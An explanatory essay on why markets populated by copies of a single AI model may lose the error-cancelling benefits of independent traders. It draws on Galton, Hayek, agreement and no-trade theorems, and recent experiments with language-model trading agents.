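# Markets Populated by Copies of One AI Model and the Loss of Independent Aggregation

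## Markets of AI copies and the value of independent errors

A market of copies is one in which all or most of the traders are instances of one AI model. Such markets pose a problem because people use prices as forecasts as well as terms of trade. The price of a share pools the judgments of everyone who buys or sells it, and it can be more accurate than any single trader, partly because traders know different things and partly because some err too high and others too low, so their mistakes tend to cancel. Copies of one model can still know different things, but they are likely to make many of the same mistakes, which do not cancel. Work on the problem draws on statistics, the economics of information, the history of market crashes and the philosophy of joint action. Since 2025 researchers have also run experiments in which language models trade with one another.

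### What copies share and what can differ

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) documents DX Terminal Pro, a crypto market in which AI agents did all the trading for 21 days. Every agent used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Human users put real money into accounts called vaults and configured the agents that managed them. The agents traded twelve memecoins, which are crypto tokens with no business or earnings behind them. The system asked each agent for a decision about 12 to 15 times an hour and logged about 7.5 million such calls.

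A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) in a text is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation uses billions of numbers called weights, which the developers set by training the model on very large amounts of text. A copy is one running instance of the model. All copies use the same weights, so philosophers can reasonably ask whether a thousand copies are a thousand traders or one agent with a thousand accounts. Each copy starts from a text called the prompt, which for a trading agent typically contains instructions, the state of the account, recent prices and any news.

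Chance also affects the output, to a degree set by the sampling temperature. At zero, the program always takes the most probable continuation. At one, it draws at random in proportion to the computed probabilities. Between the two, it still draws at random but gives the most probable continuation extra weight. The DX agents ran at 0.6. If the model computed a 70 percent probability for "buy" and 30 percent for "hold", sampling at 0.6 would change these to roughly 80 and 20 percent, so two copies with identical prompts could still act differently.

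Agents with the same weights share a prior, meaning the probabilities a trader assigns before seeing any private evidence. They also share habits of weighing evidence, such as how much a rising price or a confident press release counts. If those habits lead agents to overvalue some kind of token, they do so in every vault. The DX agents differed in the money in their vaults, the strategies their owners had switched on, and their slider settings, one of which guided how much of its funds an agent spent on a trade.

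Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a second real market of copies in *Project Deal* (2026). Over one week, AI agents traded household goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and the answers became the prompt for that person's agent. The agents then bargained on the office chat system without human intervention. In the run that counted, all 69 agents used Claude Opus 4.5, and they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

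The copies had plenty to trade because their owners wanted different things, but the owners' instructions about how to bargain had little detectable effect on prices. People who asked for aggressive selling got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices, and Anthropic found no statistically significant effect after controlling for those prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay less either. The sample is small, so Anthropic could have missed a modest effect. The agents followed instructions about manner very well (one haggled as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request), so agents in a market can sound different while bargaining in much the same way.

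When a price is supposed to forecast something, the most important difference between traders is in their private signals, the evidence one trader has and the others lack. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, built experimental markets in which three traders each received part of the evidence on a yes-or-no question, and the parts together settled the answer. In eight of the twelve teams, all three traders ran the same model. Copies with different evidence have something to learn from one another's orders, even though they would all interpret a given piece of evidence in much the same way.

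Keeping copies from talking to each other does not make them independent. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets of 15 agents with different mandates, cash and shareholdings. No agent saw which model the others ran or how they reasoned. When a company announced a new share issue, using the same text in every market, markets of Mistral copies produced only buy orders and markets of Qwen copies only sell orders. Of 30 markets that mixed three models, four were one-sided. Agents could also hold, so one-sided orders do not prove that every copy had the same opinion. Trading before the announcement also differed between the markets.

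### Why averaging works

The standard example of a crowd that estimates better than its members comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the best guesses. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the tickets, threw out 13 as defective or illegible and ranked the remaining 787. The middle guess was 1,207 lb and the true weight was 1,198 lb, an error of under one percent (Galton, 1907, *Vox Populi*).

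Both figures were slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, rechecked Galton's worksheets and found a true weight of 1,197 lb and a middle guess of 1,208 lb. The mean of all the guesses was also 1,197 lb. Individual guesses were much less accurate, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical miss) of about 62 lb.

If the 787 errors were unrelated and leaned neither high nor low overall, their mean would typically miss by about 62/√787, or 2.2 lb, so an exact hit is a little lucky but unsurprising. If the guesses had been just as good individually but strongly correlated, at 0.7 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the mean would typically have missed by about 52 lb. The Plymouth errors were therefore probably close to independent, although one contest is weak evidence, especially one that people remember because its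 result was so accurate.

Galton partly understood why the crowd's estimate was accurate. He wrote that the judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like", and that the entrants ranged from expert butchers and farmers to people guided by their own fancies. He also noticed that the guesses did not follow the usual bell curve, and suggested that competitors might have relied on a few different methods or formulas. Copies of one AI model may all rely on the same method.

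### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose N forecasters each make an error with standard deviation σ, and any two of their errors have correlation ρ. To find the error of the average, add up the N errors and divide by N. The variance of the sum (the square of its standard deviation) contains σ² once for each forecaster and ρσ² once for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² and rearranging gives:

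variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The term (1 − ρ)/N shrinks toward zero as the number of traders N grows. The term ρ does not depend on N, so adding traders cannot reduce the error of the average below σ√ρ.

The same result yields an effective number of forecasters, the number of independent forecasters who would be as informative as the correlated group. An average of n independent forecasts has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives:

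effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. For 100 traders with an individual error of 10, the figures run as follows.

| Error correlation ρ | Error of the average | Effective number of forecasters | Ceiling for any crowd size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
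| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the loss occurs at low correlations. A correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect between two people, halves the effective size of a crowd of a hundred traders. At 0.7, a hundred traders provide less information than two independent ones, and a million would provide hardly any more. The 0.7 figure is illustrative, but researchers have measured the correlation for actual language models since the early 2020s.

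Traders with more money or conviction move a market price more, so the price is more complicated than a simple average. These unequal weights don't reduce the variance. They increase the part that shrinks as traders are added and leave unchanged the part set by ρ, the correlation between traders' errors.

The correlation is between forecasters' errors, not their answers. Two forecasters who are always right always agree, which is harmless. Greater accuracy can also make up for correlated errors. A hundred copies with ρ = 0.7 would match a hundred independent traders with an error of 10 if each copy's own error were about 1.2. This demands roughly eight times the accuracy of the people they replace, but a good model may achieve it on some questions.

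A crowd with a large shared error also looks more reliable than it is. Each trader's error has a shared part, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The spread of the traders' estimates reflects only the individual part. With σ = 10 and ρ = 0.7, a hundred estimates would have a standard deviation of about 5.5. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would conclude that the average was accurate to within about 0.55, when its typical error is 8.4, about fifteen times larger.

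Raising the sampling temperature makes the copies disagree more, which lowers the measured correlation, but it only adds noise around the model's typical answer. In the example, the shared part of the error has a variance of 70 and the individual part 30. If extra randomness raised the individual part to 130, the correlation would fall from 0.7 to 0.35, but the average of 100 copies would still err by 8.4. The price becomes more accurate only if the shared part shrinks. Private signals can shrink it, because a copy with good evidence of its own relies less on the common prior.

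### How far AI has entered real markets

So far investors seem to use generative AI mainly for analysis. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) inferred hedge funds' use of it by testing whether information ChatGPT extracted from companies' conference calls explained the funds' quarterly trades beyond what ordinary financial figures could. By that measure, 21 percent of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022, over 40 percent in 2023 and close to 60 percent in 2024. Hedge funds that relied on it more earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percent a year higher. Other investment companies saw no significant gain, and hedge funds that had already hired AI specialists gained much more than those that had not, so access to the same model did not make the funds' results alike.

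ChatGPT outages give more direct evidence. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, compared US stock trading during outages with trading at other times. Their university's account, Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports eight outages between February and August 2023 and a fall in trading volume of roughly 10 percent. Volume declined markedly only about half an hour into an outage. It should have dropped at once if ChatGPT had been placing the orders, so investors were presumably using it to digest information before they traded. The fall was larger for companies with fresh news. Cheng and colleagues also found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run.

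*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines a larger set of outages, 21 in 2023 and 2024, and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. During outages, trading volume among retail investors (individuals trading for themselves) fell by 5.6 percent, and signs of disagreement among investors increased. Stocks also moved together less. A single common movement accounted for 14.1 percent of the variation in five-minute returns within an industry during outages, compared with 20.8 percent in normal periods. When ChatGPT was available, prices reversed within days of waves of retail selling, which suggests overreaction rather than good information. The data did not include individual accounts or what people typed into ChatGPT, so the link from chatbot to trade is inferred from timing.

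The two outage studies do not have to contradict each other, because a tool can make each investor better informed while making investors' remaining mistakes more alike. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* builds a model on that premise, in which market efficiency first rises with the use of language models and then falls. In its stock data, the efficiency gains at the companies most exposed to ChatGPT peaked about ten and a half months after the launch. The averaging formula shows how a price can become less accurate even when every trader improves. If 100 traders each have an individual error of 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, their average errs by about 3.3. If they all adopt an AI tool that cuts the individual error to 7 but raises the correlation to 0.4, their average errs by about 4.5.

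Hedge funds as a group do not show this kind of sameness yet. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) found that the returns of AI hedge funds move together less than those of their non-AI peers. These funds have been growing since the early 2010s, well before anyone could pay for access to a chatbot, and a proprietary system built by one firm is close to the opposite of a copy.

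AI that places orders itself is newer. In May 2026 Robinhood (2026), a large US retail broker, let customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated account, in a test version limited to shares. In November, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that professional traders doubt agents will take over their work soon, pointing to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. No stock or bond market is yet known to consist of copies of one model, and the memecoin contest and the office sale are small by comparison. But Robinhood's customers choose which AI to connect, and the company states that it does not monitor or audit these agents, so a large share of its agent accounts could come to run on one model without the broker keeping track.

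## 1945: Hayek on dispersed knowledge

The best-known economic argument for relying on market prices concerns knowledge that is spread across many people. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek observed that each member of a society has only a few pieces of the knowledge needed to make the best use of its resources, and that these pieces are often incomplete and contradictory. Someone who knew every want, resource and technique could work out the best use by logic alone, so Hayek thought that economists who treated all of this knowledge as given had assumed the problem away.

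Hayek separated two kinds of knowledge. The first is scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, and he granted that well-chosen experts might command the best of it. But a great deal also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine or a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. One of his examples was a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. Almost everyone knows something of this sort that others do not, and it soon goes out of date. Statistics cannot convey it, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decision.

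The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek argued that prices provide the information he needs, and used tin as an example. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or one source of supply disappears. Tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and users economize without needing to know which event happened or where. A few people who know directly of the change shift their resources in response, others fill the gaps this leaves, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, to the substitutes for those substitutes, and to everything made from any of them. Hayek compared a producer in this system to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

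The essay was part of a long dispute over central planning. About 25 years earlier, Ludwig von Mises had argued that a society with an extensive division of labour could not survive without the price system. Many people ridiculed the claim, but by 1945 even the socialist economist Oskar Lange was promising Mises a statue in the halls of the future Central Planning Board. Hayek compared the practical task of bringing everyone's scattered knowledge to one planner with that of giving each person only the little extra information needed to fit his plans to those of others, which prices do efficiently.

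### Private data and ways of reading them

Hayek describes a different benefit from the one Galton found in the ox-weighing contest, because the tin example does not depend on mistakes cancelling out. He attributed the stability of an economy's totals to constant deliberate adjustment, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver, and even denied that it comes from random changes cancelling out.

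A market price can pool both private data and different interpretations of that data. One trader might know that a mine has flooded. Some traders might expect a flooded mine to stay shut for a month and others for a year, and the average of many such estimates is usually better than a typical one. Copies of one AI model with different local data still bring varied data to the market, but not varied interpretations.

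Suppose 100 traders estimate what an asset is worth, and the price is the average of their estimates. Each trader's private data contain noise with a typical size of 10. Each trader also makes a reading error, a mistake about what the data mean, with a typical size of 5. A single trader is typically off by about 11.2, the square root of 10² + 5², whether or not the others make the same reading error.

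If the traders' reading errors are independent, averaging reduces both those errors and the private noise, and the price is off by √(125/100), or about 1.1. If all the traders make the same reading error, averaging still reduces the private noise to 1 but leaves the reading error at 5, so the price is off by √(1 + 25), or about 5.1.

| Market | Price error, separate reading errors | Price error, common reading error |
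|---|---|---|
| 100 traders, as above | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 400 traders | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| 100 traders, private noise halved | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 100 traders, reading error halved | 1.0 | 2.7 |

More traders and better local data hardly help a market of copies, though on Hayek's account they should improve a market. Improving how well the model reads evidence helps a lot, but the accuracy needed to match a crowd of people rises with the size of the crowd. To match 100 people with separate reading errors, the model would have to read evidence ten times as well as they do, and to match 10,000 people, a hundred times as well. Dividing the 100 traders equally between two models with unrelated reading errors would reduce the price error from 5.1 to 3.7.

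*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports an extreme case of a shared reading error. Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, ran small markets in which eight copies of one model traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. The copies decided how to act on a good or bad private signal, which was right 70 percent of the time. A pricing program raised the price after each purchase and lowered it after each sale. Normally a white signal pointed to 100 and a blue one to 0. In one variation, the instructions plainly stated that red was the good signal and green the bad one, the reverse of the usual association in finance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, with its copies selling on good signals and buying on bad ones.

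Under the experiment's main pricing rule, traders who correctly read six good signals and two bad ones would move the price from 50 to about 97. If they read all eight backwards, they would move it to about 3, which is badly wrong even though the data are dispersed and mostly accurate. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet traded much the same whatever the colours, so an update can remove a reading error from every copy at once, and could also introduce one.

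### Can local knowledge go into a prompt?

Copies contribute private data only if someone gives it to them. A prompt in ordinary language avoids Hayek's objection to statistics because it does not force things into categories. For example, an owner can write that the older of two presses is free until Thursday but jams on thick card. A planner in 1945 could not have read a million such notes, but a million copies can read one each.

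Some knowledge is harder to write down. An experienced buyer may sense that a supplier is in trouble without being able to say why, and people leave out a great deal because they do not realize it matters. Hayek wrote that others can use a person's local knowledge only if they leave the decisions to him or have his "active coöperation". Claude's interviews with employees before Anthropic's office sale were cooperation of this kind, and they were probably adequate for second-hand household goods. Interviews would work less well where circumstances change by the hour, because the owner would have to keep noticing and reporting the changes. An agent with access to a firm's stock records and messages could track some of these changes itself, assuming that anyone still has a reason to gather the information.

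In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu raised a more basic doubt about what would count as private information for an AI trader outside the laboratory, since almost all the information available to AI is public. If the copies in the example above had only the same public data, they would all share the noise of 10 as well. The price set by a hundred traders would then be off by 11.2, the same error as with one trader.

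Owners might also hope to vary how their copies interpret information by giving them different characters. Hansen and Lee tested this by telling agents to act as a professional trader, a robo-adviser following fixed rules, or a typical human partly driven by greed and fear. The agents traded in very similar ways, and their explanations showed that they ignored the assigned character. Assigned traits have changed models' answers in other research, so this result may be specific to a simple task based on an obvious calculation. Still, it is consistent with the weak effect of bargaining instructions in the office sale. So far, prompts seem better at giving copies different facts than different judgment.

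### Central planning by another route?

Hayek defined central planning as one authority directing the whole economic system under one plan. A market of copies resembles this in one respect, because a single company decides, through training, how every trader will weigh evidence. When the company replaces the model, every trader's judgment changes at the same time.

A defender of such markets can reply that copies fed different data are dispersed in exactly Hayek's sense. No authority gives them orders or collects what they know. Each acts on local information for its own owner, and prices coordinate their actions. The defender can also cite Hayek's concession that a single body of experts might hold general knowledge. The copies share largely this kind of knowledge, while the circumstances of time and place stay in their separate prompts, so on this view the market centralizes only what can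 safely be centralized.

The reply is right about the data, and "central planning" is the wrong name for a system without a plan, but the reply is less convincing about judgment. Hayek wanted to leave the whole decision to the "man on the spot", including what the local facts mean. Someone who has dealt with a mine for years knows how much to discount the rumours about it, which is hardly general knowledge.

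Hayek also qualified his concession by noting that relying on experts shifts the difficulty to selecting them. An ordinary market does some of this selecting, because traders who read evidence badly tend to lose money to those who read it well. If every trader reads evidence the same way, nobody can profit from a shared mistake, and losses are a weaker sign that one exists.

### Copies pooling private evidence

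The defender's reply also assumes that copies can combine their separate data by trading. This is easy in the tin example, where a manufacturer only has to notice that tin costs more. It is harder for traders who are forecasting something, because they must infer from other people's orders what those people know. Hayek made a related point against the economist Joseph Schumpeter. A set of facts may logically settle a question, but if several people each hold only some of the facts, someone still has to explain how they arrive at the answer.

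Galanis built his experimental markets around this gap. Agents traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a million, which was determined by three yes-or-no facts about sales in different countries. Each fact had an even chance of being true. Three agents took turns trading, and an automatic market maker adjusted the price, which ran from 0 to 1 and could be read as the probability of Yes. The puzzle had four versions, called information structures, and in theory fully rational traders would reach the right price in all of them.

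In the easiest structure, each trader saw one of three facts, and the answer was Yes if at least two were true. All three were true. The first trader, seeing one true fact, should estimate a 75% chance of Yes and trade until the price is 0.75. The second trader can infer from that price that the first saw a true fact, combine it with the true fact they saw themselves, and move the price to 1.

The hardest structure was a version of the logic puzzle in which people can see everyone's hat except their own. Each trader saw two of the three facts, and the answer was Yes only if exactly two were true. All three were again true, so the correct answer was No.

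- The first trader sees that B and C are true but does not know A, so the price should be 0.5. Had B and C both been false, this trader would have known the answer was No and moved the price to 0. The others can therefore infer that at least one of B and C is true.
- The second trader sees that A and C are true and also leaves the price at 0.5. Had C been false, B would have had to be true, and the second trader would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. The third trader can therefore infer that C is true.
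- The third trader sees that A and B are true, concludes that all three are, and should move the price to 0.

Galanis ran a first wave of 1,772 markets in January 2026, with eight teams of three copies and four mixed teams. He ran another 576 in April with three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), using one team for each model and a fourth that combined all three. The last two columns of the table give the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct price.

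| Structure | Yes requires | Each trader sees | Median price of correct outcome, January | Close to correct, January | Close to correct, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two true facts | one fact | near 1 | 69% | 81% |
| Medium | three true facts (the third trader sees a false one) | one fact | near 1 | 69% | 100% |
| Hard | three true facts | one fact | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | exactly two true facts | two facts | 0.5 | 19% | 17% |

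In the two easier structures, the typical market worked almost perfectly, even though two thirds of the teams consisted of copies. This supports the claim that copies with different data can pool that data through a price. In the harder structures, markets failed where traders had to reason about several other traders in sequence. Human subjects have a similar limit, rarely managing more than two such steps. Allowing the agents to post public comments did not help, although three truthful comments would have settled the question. The agents became less forthcoming as the puzzles got harder.

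The stronger models failed differently in the hardest structure. The share of markets that were confidently wrong, with a price more than 0.9 from the truth, fell from 30 to 10 percent, while the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 38 to 66 percent. A price of 0.5 is less harmful than a confident mistake, but an observer learns nothing from it. In the hard structure, 19 percent of the April markets were still confidently wrong. Newer models have since appeared and may manage the longer chains of reasoning.

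The experiment provides much less evidence on whether mixing models helps. Galanis measured a team's diversity by the spread of its members' scores on a general index of capability, so three different models of equal capability counted as no more diverse than three copies. In the first wave, greater spread had no significant effect on errors in the average or median market and reduced them only in the worst fifth. The most diverse team combined Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 46, with models that scored 19 and 15, so any benefit may have come from a strong trader correcting weak ones. The private facts were also certain and needed no interpretation, which made conditions nearly ideal for pooling private data but left little chance for differences in how models read evidence to matter.

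### Following one's own evidence

A price can pool traders' private information only if they act on it. Traders who ignore their own signals and follow the crowd add no information to the price, and Hansen and Lee mainly wanted to find out whether AI agents do this. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four AI models. The professionals bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 46 to 51 percent of decisions, depending on the version of the game. The AI agents did so in 61 to 97 percent. The professionals bought or sold regardless of their signals in about 20 percent of decisions, compared with 0 to 9 percent for the agents. When the agents disregarded their signals, they traded against the crowd.

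The models varied widely around these averages. In the version with the 61 percent average, Llama 3 followed its signal fully in 98 percent of decisions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in only 37 percent, mostly because it often declined to trade on one of the two signals. All four models are now old. To explain the result, Liu suggested that finance professionals help produce AI training data and may have taught the models not to herd.

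The agents acted independently partly because they failed to learn from the price. In nearly two thirds of decisions they valued the asset from their own signal alone, ignoring the information in earlier trades. In one case the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales. An agent considering a bad signal calculated that the asset was worth 30 and decided to buy, overlooking the evidence behind the other traders' sales. In the second version of the game, following the crowd would have been more profitable in over a third of decisions, but the agents never did so. When Hansen and Lee told them that following the crowd was the best choice, they often complied, and their expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit may therefore see more herding than the untuned models show.

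A market can have less herding without having fewer shared errors. Herding here means copying other traders despite one's own evidence, and the copies of Claude 3.5 that read red as bad were not copying other traders. Hansen and Lee did not study the effects of many firms relying on one model. Mixing models may do little to reduce herding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that agents running on different models can still move together through their interactions, and that preventing this requires independent environments for them to interact in.

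## 1976 to 1982: Why traders with one prior should not bet

Traders who ignore the reasons behind other people's orders accept bets that they should refuse. Rational traders consider those reasons, and between 1976 and 1982 economists proved that if such traders share a prior and know one another to be rational, they have no reason to bet against each other, even if their private evidence points in opposite directions. People often do bet against each other, so some economists took the result as a sign that its assumptions were wrong. Copies of one AI model come closer to satisfying those assumptions than people do.

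### Agreeing to disagree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their estimates, and trust each other, have common knowledge of those estimates.

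For the proof, let P be the narrowest fact that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's evidence divides P into separate cases, and that person knows which case holds. Because the first person's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q₁, in every case. A probability that equals q₁ in each case also equals q₁ over the whole of P. The second person's evidence divides P into different cases, but by the same argument the probability over P is q₂. Both q₁ and q₂ are the probability of the same event given P, under the same prior, so they are equal.

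Two people with the same prior can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In Aumann's example, there are four equally likely states, the event occurs in states 1 and 4, and the true state is 1. The first person learns that the state is 1 or 2 and gives the event a probability of 1/2. The second learns only that the state is not 4 and gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate. They will agree if they announce their estimates in turn, starting with the second person, whose announcement of 1/3 rules out state 4. If the state were 3, the first person would have learned that it was 3 or 4, and would now know that the event had not occurred. When the first person instead announces 1/2, the second can rule out state 3 and also moves to 1/2.

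### The two-copy bet

The same reasoning rules out a simple bet. Suppose an asset will pay 100 or 0 with equal chance, and two copies each get an independent signal that is right 70 percent of the time. The first copy gets a good signal and values the asset at 70. The second, which owns the asset, gets a bad signal and values it at 30. At a price of 60, the buyer expects to gain 10 and the seller expects to gain 30, but they cannot both gain because the sale only moves money from one to the other.

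- The buyer's bid of 60 reveals its good signal, since a copy with bad news would not bid so high. The seller combines this with its own bad signal. The two cancel, and the seller now values the asset at 50, so it would still gladly sell at 60.
- The seller's acceptance reveals its bad signal. If it had also seen good news, it would have valued the asset at about 84 and refused.
- The buyer now knows both signals. The asset is worth 50, and it has paid 60.

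A careful buyer goes through these steps before bidding and sees that a successful bid of 60 would lose 10 on average. Bidding less does not help, because a seller that has inferred the buyer's good news will refuse anything under 50. At exactly 50 neither side expects a gain, so even the slightest dislike of risk prevents the sale.

### From beliefs to trades

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the argument to any number of traders and any form of voluntary trade. Their opening example is a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the season and wonders whether to speculate on it. Their theorem has four conditions:

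- No trader enjoys risk for its own sake.
- The initial allocation leaves no gains from exchange. Before the private information arrives, no further contract on the asset's outcome could help one trader without hurting another.
- Traders agree on how likely each signal is under each outcome. Milgrom and Stokey call such beliefs concordant.
- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone finds it acceptable. Common knowledge of rationality ensures this.

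Under these conditions nobody strictly gains from trading on private information, and traders who dislike risk do not trade at all. Suppose it were common knowledge that everyone wanted a certain trade. Before receiving any signals, the traders would all have welcomed a contract to make that trade if those circumstances arose and to do nothing otherwise. But the second condition rules out any such contract still being unsigned, so there can be no such trade.

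The third condition is weaker than a common prior. Traders can start with different odds, bet on them in a first round, and still have no reason to trade again when private news arrives, as long as they would all interpret the news the same way, as copies largely do. When traders interpret news differently, they have a reason to bet against each other, and their interpretations average out in the price. A market of copies loses both that reason to trade and the averaging.

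The shared reading can be wrong. If both copies in the example wrongly started from a 70 percent chance of payment, their opposite signals would cancel and they would agree on a value of 70. Neither would bet against that price, even though it was 20 too high. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), which applies agreement theorems to collaboration between language models, also notes that agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

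*On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (Tirole, 1982) derives the no-trade result by adding up traders' expected gains. It considers a purely speculative market, in which gains sum to zero and nobody trades for insurance. A trader who does not enjoy risk takes part only if the expected gain, given the private signal and the price, is at least zero. Each trader's expected gain can then be averaged over all the signals that fit the price. Because the traders share a prior, the same probabilities apply to all of them, so these averages must sum to zero. None is negative, so each is zero. Tirole gives the example of a seminar speaker who offers to bet that a proposition is true. Only listeners who have a counterexample in mind will accept, so the speaker should not make the offer.

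Tirole also examined buying in order to resell. In his example, a stock pays 1 each period, and traders halve the value of money for each period of waiting, which makes the stock worth 1. Two traders sell it back and forth at 2, 3, 5, 9 and so on. Every purchase looks fair to a buyer who thinks one period ahead, because the price paid equals half the sum of the next dividend and the next price. But each trader would do best to sell once and never buy back, and if both plan this, one will find no buyer. Tirole proved that such a bubble cannot arise among a finite number of rational traders who plan over the whole life of the stock. Two copies of one AI model would have especially good reason to expect each other to have the same exit plan.

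### How closely copies fit the assumptions

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that tastes differ from person to person but not that probabilities do. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily", and suggested that each might suspect the other of systematic errors in weighing evidence. Copies of one AI model have less basis for this suspicion, because a copy that suspects another of bias has equal reason to suspect itself.

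Hanson (2006) argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that people can rationally keep different priors only if they disagree about where those priors came from. If a random gene makes someone more optimistic than her sister, she could just as easily have inherited her sister's gene, so she has no reason to trust her own prior more. Copies of one model got their prior from the same training. An owner's instruction to "be optimistic" resembles the random gene, since another owner might equally have written "be pessimistic". A rational copy might obey the instruction but should not treat it as evidence about the asset.

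Copies may share a prior without knowing it. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, showed that Aumann's conclusion can fail if people do not commonly know which prior they share, or that each of them updates it correctly. In the two-copy bet, the seller can interpret a bid of 60 only if it knows how the bidder thinks, and in an anonymous market it may not know that the bidder is a copy. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports an experiment on a similar problem, in which two copies of a model had the same background stories while playing a game of clues. When nobody told them that they shared these stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both now old models, showed little sign of working it out.

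The theorems also require traders to update their beliefs as probability theory prescribes. Language models do not always do this, particularly when evidence conflicts, according to research cited in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026). Even if copies of a model all depart from the rule in the same way, they can still disagree when their information differs, as Zimper (2007) proved in *Half empty, half full and the possibility of agreeing to disagree*.

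In one of Zimper's rules, an optimist's bias grows more when the news is less probable. Suppose two copies use this rule, with a 10 percent weight on optimism, to judge an event with a 50 percent chance. The copy with no news estimates 55 percent. The other learns which of ten equally likely cards someone has drawn and estimates 76 percent, even though the card has nothing to do with the event. Even if each knows the other's estimate and how it arose, they would still disagree and could trade. If both had seen the card, they would agree.

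### What can still make copies trade

Copies of one model do trade, in experiments and in markets such as DX Terminal Pro, so at least one of the conditions for no trade must fail there. Whether the trading improves the price depends on which condition fails.

**Different needs, mandates and endowments** carry no information about an asset's value, but they let traders who have news act on it. Suppose some sellers in the two-copy example need cash and would accept 60 whatever their signal, and the buyer cannot tell which sellers these are. A buyer with good news gains 10 on average from a seller who needs cash. Other sellers accept only when they have bad news, which happens 42 percent of the time, and the buyer then loses 10. The bid of 60 therefore breaks even once about 30 percent of sellers need cash. The buyer can then bid above 50 without expecting a loss, so its good news is reflected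 in the price. A seller whose need is public provides no such cover, because everyone knows that its acceptance is unrelated to value.

Prompts can give copies of a model different information or only different attitudes. A local fact in a copy's prompt is a private signal, which ought to move the price but does not by itself justify a bet. A prompt that only assigns an attitude can produce bets that are not based on information, though it may produce fewer than the owners expect, since assigned characters had little effect in Hansen and Lee's experiment.

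Sampling noise adds trading volume because it can put two copies with identical prompts and nothing to disagree about on opposite sides of a trade. Conversations between instances are also erratic: *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) found that they vary widely in whether they reach agreement, and that a regular pattern appears only in the average of many. Random orders can hide informed ones, much as orders from the sellers who need cash do, but the owners of the randomly trading copies bear the losses.

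A trader who ignores why the other side wants to trade does put information into the price, but at their own expense. Two copies that did this would trade at 60, and the buyer would lose 10 on average. Anyone watching their orders could infer both signals. Economists call this kind of reasoning cursed, after the winner's curse in auctions. When an item is worth the same to every bidder, the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated its value most. Sensible bidders allow for this, and make a larger allowance when they have more rivals.

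Language models do not allow enough for the winner's curse, the tendency of the winning bidder to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. In the sealed-bid auctions of *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), where the winner paid its own bid, winners lost 2.54 on average with four bidders and 5.55 with seven. People make the same mistake, even with experience. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) cites a 1989 experiment in which construction managers who bid for a living did no better than students. People usually improve with practice, but a copy of a model with fixed weights starts afresh each time unless its prompt contains a record of earlier auctions. Better reasoning would protect the copies' owners, but it could also lead the copies to place fewer orders, leaving other traders with less to learn from.

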